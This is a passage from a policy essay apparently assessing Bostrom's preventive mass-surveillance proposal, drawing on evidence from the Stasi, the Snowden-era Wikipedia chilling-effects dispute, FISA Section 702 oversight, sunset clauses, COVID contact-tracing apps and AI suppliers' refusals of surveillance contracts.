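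The self-employment result is the least certain, since it narrowly misses statistical significance in two of the stricter tests. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024) cites research that found no lasting effect of communism on East German entrepreneurship. Both findings could be true if something else offset the damage in East Germany as a whole. The same paper describes how fear of the Stasi led people to rely on circles of family and close friends, which were harder for informers to infiltrate. It suggests that these closed circles later cut inventors off from outside knowledge.

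Lichter and colleagues calculate that the Stasi could account for up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. This figure deserves less confidence than the others because it extrapolates well beyond the typical differences in the data. Counties on either side of a border typically differed in informer density by about one standard deviation, while a country with no informers would be nearly three standard deviations below the average. Earlier estimates of the share, from simpler comparisons, were about 7 percent.

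The survey began after the Berlin Wall fell, so it shows how surveillance harmed people but not whether that harm weakened the government. Some of the harm probably helped the government, because people who distrust strangers and take little interest in politics are less likely to organize a protest. Lost income was more dangerous to the government, since East Germans could see that West Germans were richer. Under a world government, people would have no outside country to compare themselves with, so they might never notice that they were 5 percent poorer than they could have been.

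Lichter and colleagues expect electronic surveillance to harm trust between people less than informing by friends does, though it could still damage trust in institutions.

### Chilling effects

Surveillance has a chilling effect when it discourages people from doing something lawful. Researchers can rarely measure this, because people seldom learn about surveillance all at once. An exception came in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA.

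*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the Snowden disclosures. The articles covered subjects such as dirty bombs and Al Qaeda. Penney took the subjects from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19 percent, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

Views might have been falling anyway, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. The second line started about a third lower than the first ended, or about a quarter lower when he excluded the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. With that article excluded, views had also been rising before the disclosures and kept falling after them, which suggested a lasting effect.

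The study became evidence in a lawsuit by Wikipedia's parent foundation against the NSA, and the government hired a statistician to respond to the study. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019) pointed out that only two of the 48 articles had their busiest month in May 2013, just before the disclosures, while 35 had peaked earlier. He found no long-term decline in data that ran to 2018.

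The count of peaks is weaker evidence than it seems. If views had fluctuated at random over the study's 32 months, only one or two articles would have peaked in May 2013. But 18 articles peaked between January and April 2013, about three times as many as chance would produce. That April, two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, and a fertilizer plant in Texas that stored ammonium nitrate exploded. Many people probably looked up explosives and terrorism, then lost interest for reasons unrelated to the NSA. In a model that allows only one break, in June, much of the resulting decline in views could look like an effect of the disclosures.

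In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answered that the four articles people rated as most sensitive fit the predicted pattern. These articles covered improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, subjects that the events of April would have made popular. The ammonium nitrate article had nearly three times as many views in April as in March or May. Penney found the same pattern after replacing April's figure with an average, but this would not remove any interest that lingered into May. Salzberg replied in the *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019) that the model was flawed whether Penney applied it to single articles or to totals. A court later dismissed the case on the ground that it would expose state secrets, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

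The disclosures may well have put some readers off, but the Wikipedia data can't show how many or for how long. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid these subjects if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

A ruler loses little if surveillance deters people from reading about car bombs. A preventive surveillance regime might do more harm by deterring students from working on dangerous viruses, since some of them would have developed the vaccines that could one day make the system unnecessary. Bostrom concedes that the loss might be broader, because people who believe everything they do is recorded might become guarded and conventional.

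### What governments pay

Lichter and colleagues count about 85,000 regular Stasi employees in the 1980s, or 0.5 percent of East Germany's population. That was about one worker in a hundred, so if they earned average pay, their wages would have been around 1 percent of the country's total.

China's domestic security budget, which covers police, courts and prisons as well as surveillance, was about 1.24 trillion yuan in 2017, according to the researcher Adrian Zenz. That was more than the military budget but only about 1.5 percent of GDP, and governments in the European Union spend a similar share on police, courts, prisons and fire services. It was also about $140 per person, the same figure Bostrom uses to illustrate the price of monitoring alone. Spending at this level did not put China's government in danger of bankruptcy.

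Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) write in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labor of surveillance. They compare six systems, from license plate readers in the United States to a policing platform in China, but they base the claim about cost and labor on earlier work, not their own measurements.

AI could let a government watch everyone closely, which matters far more than the wages it would save. By a rough calculation, if AI had done nine-tenths of the Stasi's work for free, East Germany would have saved less than 1 percent of its wages, which would hardly have decided whether the government survived. But watching one person around the clock takes about four full-time employees, so the Stasi could watch only some people this closely, and no government could ever have done it for everyone.

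### Could it pay for itself?

For a rich country, Bostrom's suggestion that lower crime could cover the cost of surveillance is plausible. Ted Miller and colleagues estimated that crime cost the United States $2.6 trillion in 2017, most of it the value they placed on victims' lost quality of life. Monitoring every American at Bostrom's price would have cost about $46 billion, so the system would have needed to prevent less than 2 percent of that harm to cover its cost.

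Ordinary cameras might prevent barely enough crime to cover the system's cost. Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on closed-circuit cameras in 2019 and found that they reduced crime by about 13 percent on average, but had no significant effect on violent crime. Violent crime accounts for about 85 percent of the total cost of crime in America. Cutting the rest by 13 percent would save about $50 billion, slightly more than the system's cost. Cameras that followed everyone everywhere would presumably reduce crime much more, because a violent attacker could hardly avoid being identified.

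In countries where output per person is below $1,000 a year, the $140 cost is more than 14 percent of that output, and no plausible reduction in crime would cover it. "Less than 1 percent of world GDP" is an average, so a worldwide system would need rich countries to pay for poor ones indefinitely.

Even in a rich country, most of the savings would go to people who would otherwise have been victims, while the agency would still need its budget every year. A short list of forbidden acts would also rule out most of these savings.

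Bostrom's estimate also leaves out the kind of damage found in East Germany, where a one-standard-deviation increase in informers lowered incomes by about 5 percent. If electronic monitoring did only a fifth as much harm, the loss would be about as large as the cost of Bostrom's system. Bostrom expects instead that less crime would make people more trusting and so encourage new kinds of business. That could happen if the system caught thieves and left critics alone. The Stasi mainly targeted critics, so East Germany's experience doesn't show whether a system that left them alone would have this effect.

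### When repression provokes people

Governments nearly always respond to protest with repression, as the political scientist Christian Davenport concluded in a 2007 review of the research. The effect of repression on protest is much less consistent, and researchers have found both increases and decreases.

This is partly because a threat works only if obedience brings safety. Suppose the police arrest 10 percent of a town's dissidents and 1 percent of everyone else. A dissident who gives up politics cuts the risk of arrest by nine percentage points. If the police then panic and arrest 30 percent of dissidents and 25 percent of everyone else, giving up politics cuts the risk by only five points. The police are arresting far more people, but each person has less reason to obey and more reason to be angry. False positives can therefore weaken deterrence even when the government doesn't intend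 to punish the innocent.

Repression doesn't always provoke more resistance. Jason Lyall found in 2009 that Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled more or less at random later produced about 24 percent fewer insurgent attacks than similar unshelled villages. Extreme violence may leave people too frightened or too weak to fight back, even if they resent it.

The effect of repression on dissent also depends on timing. Using the archives of Guatemala's national police, Christopher Sullivan found in 2016 that dissent fell after the police targeted people who were still organizing, but rose after they attacked open protests. Karen Rasler's 1996 study of the Iranian Revolution found that repression reduced protest at first and increased it later. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel found in 2020 that Saudi critics who had been imprisoned mostly fell silent, while their online followers kept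 criticizing the government.

A preventive surveillance regime would act early, against few people and usually out of sight. Sullivan's evidence suggests that this kind of repression is the least likely to provoke a backlash, so a competent regime might see little open anger for decades.

People who behave loyally under repression could still be angry about it. In a 2019 study of Ukrainian communities that suffered in Stalin's famine of the early 1930s, Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov found that the hardest-hit places behaved more loyally than others while Moscow could still punish them, and more rebelliously whenever that threat weakened. If the same happened under a surveillance regime, the danger of rebellion would come when the regime was less able to punish people, such as during a network failure or a fight over the succession.

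### Could monitoring create attackers?

A few people can cause mass destruction, so a regime that prevented protest could still be in danger from a small number of people it had embittered. This is the concern behind the Ye Wenjie effect, in which tighter surveillance radicalizes more people. Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group and asks what experiences lead someone to become part of it. Under totalitarian rule, some people adopt the government's contempt for human life, while others become so disillusioned that they lose their empathy and come to hate humanity.

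The novel behind the name gives this argument only partial support. Ye Wenjie's main ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not totalitarian rule. Ye herself turned against humanity because her father was killed, a much worse experience than wearing a camera. Research on terrorism also points to abuse more than monitoring as a cause. James Walsh and James Piazza found in 2010 that countries suffered more terrorist attacks when their governments tortured, killed or jailed people for political reasons.

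The East German study provides a little evidence about the effects of monitoring itself. People in places that had had more informers were more willing to answer hostility with hostility and slightly more likely to favor extreme parties, though the second effect is barely significant. They also tended to withdraw from politics, and this effect was clearer than the other two.

If surveillance stopped 99 percent of attackers, it would have to radicalize enough people to increase their number a hundredfold before as many succeeded as with no surveillance. Starting from Bostrom's guess of 8,000, that would mean 800,000 attackers, or one person in 10,000. If the system stopped only half of attackers, a doubling would be enough. The vicious circle is therefore most dangerous for a system that already works badly, but smaller increases would still matter if a single successful attack could kill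 billions.

Ćirković thinks some of these people could be brought back, because anyone who turned against a totalitarian government may have first objected to it on moral grounds. That gives a government a reason to avoid abuse even if it cares only about preventing attacks.

### Rulers who need workers

Rulers have also limited repression because they needed people to work. Between 1949 and 1961, about 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left East Germany. The government could not run an economy without them, so it built the Berlin Wall. After that, only about 0.1 percent of the population left each year. The government could keep workers in the country this way, but it couldn't make them work hard or invent anything.

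Taxes give people similar influence. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that European monarchs gave more say over policy to people who could easily move or hide their wealth, because the monarchs could tax them only with their cooperation. Rulers with another source of income have less need to bargain. Michael Ross has found that since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil have been less likely than others to become democracies.

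AI could become a source of income of this kind. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil and warn that governments and companies that no longer need people's work will have little reason to invest in people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the related argument that states have served their citizens partly because they depended on citizens' taxes and labor.

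Suppose strict surveillance reduces what each person produces by 5 percent, as in the East German counties. If people's work accounts for 60 percent of the economy, the ruler's tax base shrinks by 3 percent, which is three times the cost of Bostrom's system. If machines do nearly all the work and people's share falls to 5 percent, the tax base shrinks by only 0.25 percent. Even repression harsh enough to halve what people produce would then shrink it by 2.5 percent, less than the 3 percent lost to surveillance before automation.

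Automation would also remove one motive for cruelty, because a government with robots has no use for forced labor. It could also let a government buy loyalty cheaply. Oil has allowed Kuwait and Qatar to support their citizens generously without letting them choose the government. But a ruler who supported people with wealth produced by machines could stop at any time and lose almost no income, whereas East Germany's rulers needed their citizens' labor.

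## Has oversight of surveillance held in practice?

If automation meant that rulers no longer needed their citizens' work, the main restraint left on them would be formal oversight by courts, legislatures and auditors. Oversight has the best chance of working in democracies, because judges are independent and newspapers can publish what officials would rather hide. A surveillance system that escaped control in a democracy would be unlikely to stay accountable elsewhere.

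*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera 2024) reports data from Martin Beraja, who co-wrote *AI-tocracy*, in which weak democracies became less democratic after importing surveillance AI, while mature ones did not. As with unrest in China, the decline may have led to the purchases rather than resulted from them. The data also don't show how well anyone supervised the software. The United States has an unusually long public record on that question.

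### The Church Committee and the secret court

In 1975 the US Senate set up the Church Committee to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee found that the NSA had copied millions of international telegrams over three decades, and that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. The FBI kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It also bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with an anonymous letter that he read as a suggestion to commit suicide. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) summarizes the committee's conclusion that agencies had consistently watched people for their political views and not because of any real threat.

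Congress created permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and, in 1978, passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under this law, agencies that want to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence must persuade a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

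From 1979 to 2012, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. That rate understates the court's scrutiny, because the judges also send applications back. In three months of 2013, the government made substantive changes to about a quarter of its applications after the court raised questions. The judges' dependence on the government for their facts is a bigger weakness than the low rejection rate. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The inspector general then checked the files behind 25 other applications and found apparent errors or unsupported claims in all of them.

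After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush's administration bypassed the FISA court because it considered the court's procedure too burdensome. The New York Times revealed the surveillance program in 2005, and the administration then asked the court for approval. In 2007 a judge insisted on approving each target individually. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in 2008 Congress passed Section 702 of FISA, which lets the court approve general rules once a year and the agencies choose their own foreign targets under those rules. Disclosure therefore brought the program under the law, but partly because Congress made the law more permissive.

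### What the 2013 disclosures changed

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden already knew from classified briefings that the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public learned of the collection three months later from Edward Snowden.

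Officials credited the NSA's surveillance programs with helping to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small watchdog agency whose members can read classified files, checked the claims about the phone records program. In 2014 it reported that it could find no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress ended bulk collection of phone records in 2015. A narrower replacement cost about $100 million over four years and produced one significant investigation. The NSA dropped it in 2019, and its legal authority expired in 2020.

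This is the clearest American example of successful oversight. An insider revealed a program, overseers with access checked the official justification for it, and Congress shut it down. But the process took a long time, as it had in earlier cases.

| Program | Began | First documented publicly | Years in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA copying of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 30 |
| CIA mail opening | 1953 | 1975 | 22 |
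| FBI disruption of political groups | 1956 | 1971 | 15 |
| Warrantless collection after 2001 | 2001 | 2005 | 4 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013 | 12 |

These programs stayed secret for about 17 years on average, not counting any that are still secret. The FBI program became public only because burglars stole files from a small office in Pennsylvania. Someone who took control of a surveillance system could do a great deal in 17 years, including removing the people who might expose it.

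### Searching for Americans under Section 702

Section 702 is the closest American counterpart to a preventive surveillance regime, because it authorizes continuous collection against a list of dangers that includes terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence agencies may target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect the messages Americans exchange with those targets. The FBI can then search the stored messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

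A court opinion released in 2023 showed that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches. In one case an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, but only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the FBI has also admitted improper searches related to the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests.

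The number of searches has since fallen sharply. The table combines an earlier official figure for 2021 with figures from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) and a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026).

| Year | Search terms the FBI used to look for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
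| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Much of the first drop came from a change in a default setting. FBI software had automatically included Section 702 data in agents' searches, and from 2021 agents had to opt in. The FBI also began requiring a written reason for each search of this kind and a lawyer's approval for large batches. In 2024 Congress wrote such rules into law, nearly banned searches that look only for evidence of ordinary crime, and required the FBI's deputy director to approve searches for politicians and journalists.

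According to the fact sheet, the compliance rate is 98.9 percent, and the Justice Department and the FBI's own auditors review every search for an American. If that rate applies to all of 2025, about 80 searches broke the rules. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, testified that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the true number could be much higher. ODNI's counting method also lowers the total in one way and raises it in another, because it counts a name once however many times agents search for it, but counts every term in a batch as American if even one of them is. No plausible correction would bring 7,413 back up to three million, though, so the reforms probably did reduce misuse.

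Surveillance grew over the same period, with the number of foreign targets rising from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025. The 2024 law let the government compel more kinds of companies to help and added drug trafficking to the permitted purposes. The court refused the first drug-trafficking application in February 2025 because two agencies' privacy rules for Americans were too loose, then approved a corrected version in April. Overseers thus got officials to follow the rules more closely, even as Congress expanded what those rules allowed. The list of acts forbidden under a preventive surveillance regime could grow in the same way.

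### A lapsed law and a board of one

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. This would be the first lapse since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Congress had already postponed the deadline that spring. In *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) describes an April standoff in which members of both parties insisted on a warrant requirement but settled for a ten-day extension.

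The final attempt at renewal failed for a more accidental reason. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), Democrats opposed an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes Pulte as a loyalist mortgage official and reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal again by November. The lapse shows that a surveillance power with an expiry date can lapse even when the government claims, as Michigan Public (2026) reports, that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on it.

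Yet the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, so companies still have to hand over data. The court had reportedly issued a one-year order in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on December 4, gives March 17, 2027, as the likely end date. It adds that, as of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether to revive the law through the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would be more likely to reform the program, which gives the program's supporters a reason to hurry.

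A week before the lapse, two senior Republican senators also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. A president who issued one would be bypassing Congress, as Bush did after 2001.

The oversight board that had examined the phone records is in worse condition than the law. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* mentions a report on facial recognition at airports that the board could not release without a quorum. A judge ruled two of the dismissals illegal in May 2025 (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling during the appeal.

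The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a related case. On June 29, 2026, the justices ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove members of independent executive agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). In November, James was still urging the appeals court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

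Staff of the board's only remaining member, Beth Williams, published a report on Section 702 in April 2026. It praised the program and warned that the fall in searches for Americans might cause the FBI to miss threats. That could be true, since some searches protect victims of foreign hackers. But a civil liberties lawyer called it "a BethCLOB report", and it carries little weight as an independent check. The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) found that the board was also down to a single member then, who worked part-time.

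In the earlier example of seven keyholders, the danger came from a government that controlled several of them. A government can also cause a simpler problem by leaving seats empty, as in the American case. Designers would have to decide whether the system keeps running without a missing keyholder's vote. If it did, the government would gain by not filling the position, but if it stopped, a political quarrel could leave everyone unprotected.

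### Do expiry dates work?

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Famous examples can mislead in either direction, so the most useful evidence comes from complete sets of powers that had expiry dates.

Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 permanent in 2006. The other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone, lapsed in 2020.

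Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have declared more than 80, and roughly half are still in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest one still in force in 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and presidents have renewed it every year since. Most of these emergencies support sanctions rather than surveillance, but they show how powers can persist when the person who holds them also decides whether to renew them.

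France followed a similar course after the terrorist attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended a state of emergency six times and let it end in 2017 only after moving several of its powers into ordinary law. Those powers were also due to expire, but parliament made them permanent in 2021. A trial of AI video analysis, which began with the 2024 Olympics, was due to end in March 2025. Parliament voted to continue it, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because legislators had attached it to an unrelated bill.

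Legislators usually renew surveillance powers while the danger seems to continue, because they risk being blamed for the next attack if they let a power expire and risk little by renewing it. But sunset clauses also lead to amendments. The Congressional Research Service points out that Section 702 has been amended mainly when it came up for renewal. Without a deadline, the FBI might never have accepted the 2024 rules.

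Even a high rate of renewal leads to a lapse eventually. If a legislature has to renew a surveillance system every five years and does so 95 percent of the time, the chance of a century without a lapse is only 36 percent. That would be alarming if a lapse exposed everyone to a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Section 702's transition rule reduces the danger by giving Congress about nine months to reverse a lapse while collection continues. A preventive surveillance regime could copy this rule, though legislators who know they have nine more months may use all of them.

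### COVID tracing

Governments justified pandemic tracing, a new form of mass monitoring, as an emergency measure and promised to end it when the emergency ended. China's health codes were part of a wider system of control, but several democracies built tracing systems under more outside scrutiny, as did Singapore, where one party has always governed.

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record nearby devices. It later added a token for people without a suitable phone. The government promised to use the data only to trace infections, and nearly 80 percent of residents joined. In January 2021 a minister told parliament, in answer to a question, that the police could demand the data under ordinary criminal law and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, within a month parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of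 serious crime. The government shut the system down in February 2023 and deleted the data, except for records from the murder case.

Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, had secretly collected phone data for years to fight terrorism. In March 2020 the cabinet authorized it to use this data to track people infected with COVID-19 and their contacts, without waiting for parliament. The Supreme Court ruled in April that this required legislation, and parliament passed a law in July. That autumn the state comptroller reported that about 3.5 percent of the contacts the Shin Bet had identified were infected, compared with 24 percent of those human tracers had found. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to patients who would not cooperate with tracers, which ended most of it. The government revived the tracking for a few days when the Omicron variant appeared.

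The Shin Bet kept the tool, and in May 2021 the agency texted Palestinians whose phones had been near clashes at the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, accusing them of taking part in violence. The Associated Press later found that some recipients had only lived, worked or prayed nearby.

Germany chose a different design. Its government first favored a central database, but switched in April 2020 after several hundred scientists objected and Apple refused to change restrictions on its phones. The Corona-Warn-App compared contacts on each user's own phone, so no official could look up who had met whom. It stopped sending warnings in 2023.

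A second German app, Luca, recorded visits to restaurants and bars. It encrypted the visitor lists so that a venue and the local health office had to cooperate to read them. In late 2021 police in Mainz were investigating a death outside a bar. The health office simulated an infection, the bar released its data, and the police contacted 21 possible witnesses, all without a legal basis. Local prosecutors apologized after journalists reported the case.

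| System | Who could read the contacts | Use for another purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Government, after a user uploaded them | Murder investigation | Closed in 2023 |
| Shin Bet tracking | Security service | Built for counterterrorism and used for it again | Health use ended; tool remains |
| Corona-Warn-App | Nobody centrally | None known | Closed in 2023 |
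| Luca | Venue and health office together | Witness search | Tracing ended in 2022 |

The systems that governments built only for the pandemic closed, and the one that an agency already needed for something else survived. Officials also had little reason to keep the tracing apps once vaccines and milder variants had made them nearly useless. Whether data was reused depended instead on whether someone held it in readable form. Luca required two keyholders, as structured transparency would, but both thought the police request was reasonable and neither refused. The Corona-Warn-App did better because nobody held readable data that the police could request. A preventive surveillance regime could not fully copy that design, because someone has to learn who is making a pathogen.

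### AI in domestic surveillance

AI has since made it easier to search records that no single agency controls. Flock Safety, an American company, sells license plate cameras to thousands of police departments and lets them search one another's data. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety, but records released later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and discussed whether they could charge her.

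Sania and colleagues, who include Flock among their six cases, find that such fragmented systems can escape oversight because responsibility is spread among many parties. Flock runs the network, the local department owns the camera, and an officer in another state makes the search. Centralized systems often escape oversight because executives and security agencies run them without formal review. Sania and colleagues also describe "symbolic safeguards", which exist on paper but have no real enforcement. For example, an officer who is required to give a reason for a search can type only "investigation".

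Some suppliers have set their own limits. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing certain cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit that had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, but the company acted only after the Guardian and its partners revealed what the unit was doing. The Guardian reported that the unit quickly moved the data elsewhere.

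A larger dispute followed between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic already barred law enforcement contractors from using Claude for some kinds of domestic surveillance. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials replied that they had no plans for such surveillance, that it was illegal anyway, and that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools.

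The disagreement mattered because much surveillance is lawful. American agencies can buy location histories and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. In the past, few analysts could have combined these records into a profile of every citizen, but AI could do it cheaply. The civil liberties groups that oppose renewing Section 702 without changes have asked Congress to close this "data broker loophole".

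In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for firms that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said it had the same objection to mass domestic surveillance, and after criticism it added explicit wording about this to the contract. Anthropic sued. In March, a judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

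A supplier's refusal is a check on abuse because engineers can build it into the product and because the government then has to look elsewhere or argue in public. But this check weakens as the number of suppliers grows, since the government needs only one to comply. If each supplier independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing an abusive request, the chance that all of them refuse falls from 80 percent with one supplier to 33 percent with five. Buying from several companies, which was recommended earlier to protect against hidden loyalties, therefore makes refusal a weaker check.

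Governments can also compel companies to help. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with orders under the law that preceded Section 702. The secret court ruled against it the next year, and the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. Yahoo gave in, and the public learned the details only in 2014. A company that can object publicly to a contract may not be able to do the same with a classified order.

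### Which of these checks would carry over

Nearly every correction in this record began when someone with inside knowledge told outsiders, or when a court or auditor saw the files. Elections played a smaller part because voters can't object to programs they don't know about.

Disclosure depends partly on how many people know. Suppose each insider has an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of revealing serious abuse. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63 percent with 1,000 insiders, 10 percent with 100, and 1 percent with ten. Replacing most of the staff with AI would therefore remove most of this unplanned safeguard. AI systems trained to refuse unlawful orders could also report abuse to an outside court, unless someone removed that training.

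Courts and auditors could remain effective under secrecy better, as long as they had full access and the people they checked could not dismiss them. The FBI's record improved most when the Justice Department examined its searches and reported violations to a judge who could refuse to approve the next year's rules. AI auditors could review millions of searches in the same way. The oversight board had similar access, but it lost its quorum because its members depended on the president they were supposed to check.

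Oversight would be harder if the danger were permanent. TraceTogether closed when the pandemic no longer justified it, and the phone records program ended after overseers found that it had prevented almost nothing. If a preventive surveillance regime worked against a permanent danger, neither reason for ending it would arise, and its overseers would have to correct a system they believed was saving lives. There is some precedent for this in Section 702, which the oversight board judged valuable in 2014 and again in 2023 while recommending stricter limits. Congress adopted some of those limits but has not required a warrant.

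Overseers of surveillance have had help from abroad, which a single worldwide authority would remove because no newspaper or court would be outside its reach. Snowden gave his documents to journalists in Hong Kong, where US authorities could not immediately stop publication. The European Union's highest court struck down agreements on transferring data to the United States in 2015 and 2020 because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans enough.

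Even a successful national oversight system protects mainly that country's own citizens. The proposed warrant would apply to searches for Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that agencies could still search the messages of foreigners, the program's targets, without one. If a country as large as the United States ran a worldwide system under similar rules, about 95 percent of humanity would be foreigners.

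## Would states stay inside a global scheme?

The governments of those foreigners would have to accept the system, or be unable to resist it. A climate agreement can survive a few holdouts and some cheating, because harmful emissions take years to build up and governments can penalize polluters afterwards. But if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without effective monitoring. He compares such a holdout to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is well governed and refuses only because its constitution protects privacy.

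An average country has about 42 million people. If Bostrom's guess of one in a million is right, about 42 of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual, and others like them could move to the country once they learned that it had no surveillance.

### Agreement or imposition

Bostrom describes two ways preventive surveillance could cover the whole world. States could agree to it and set up strong international institutions, or one superpower could become dominant enough to impose it on everyone in an emergency.

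Agreement could take too long, because holdouts and opposition at home can delay a treaty for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Even if each of 190 states were independently 99 percent likely to sign, the chance of all of them signing would be only about 15 percent. Fear of disaster may not be enough to secure agreement. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that getting rid of most nuclear weapons could also have saved more than ten trillion dollars.

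The most ambitious attempt was the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic activities, with inspections everywhere and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

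The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, so it also had a chance to impose control. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused to accept that control. The US government never tried this, and it might not have worked. A dominant power could find the rest of the world too large to police, lose its lead, or elect a leader who abandons the project. Force can also drive a program into secrecy. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons program, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer showed in 2011.

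### The arithmetic of leaving

If all 190 states joined and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaving in any year, any one state would probably stay for centuries. But the chance that at least one left in a given year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰, or about 17 percent, and the scheme would more likely than not lose a member within four years. Bostrom writes in a note that when many actors can each do something alone, the chance that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows.

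Penalties and shared benefits can make leaving less attractive. For instance, members could stop trading with a state that left, or share new vaccines only with each other. The table shows how much such incentives would have to achieve.

| Each state's yearly chance of leaving | Chance that at least one leaves in a year | Chance of a century with no departures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 1 in 180 million |
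| 0.01% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 0.001% | 0.19% | 83% |

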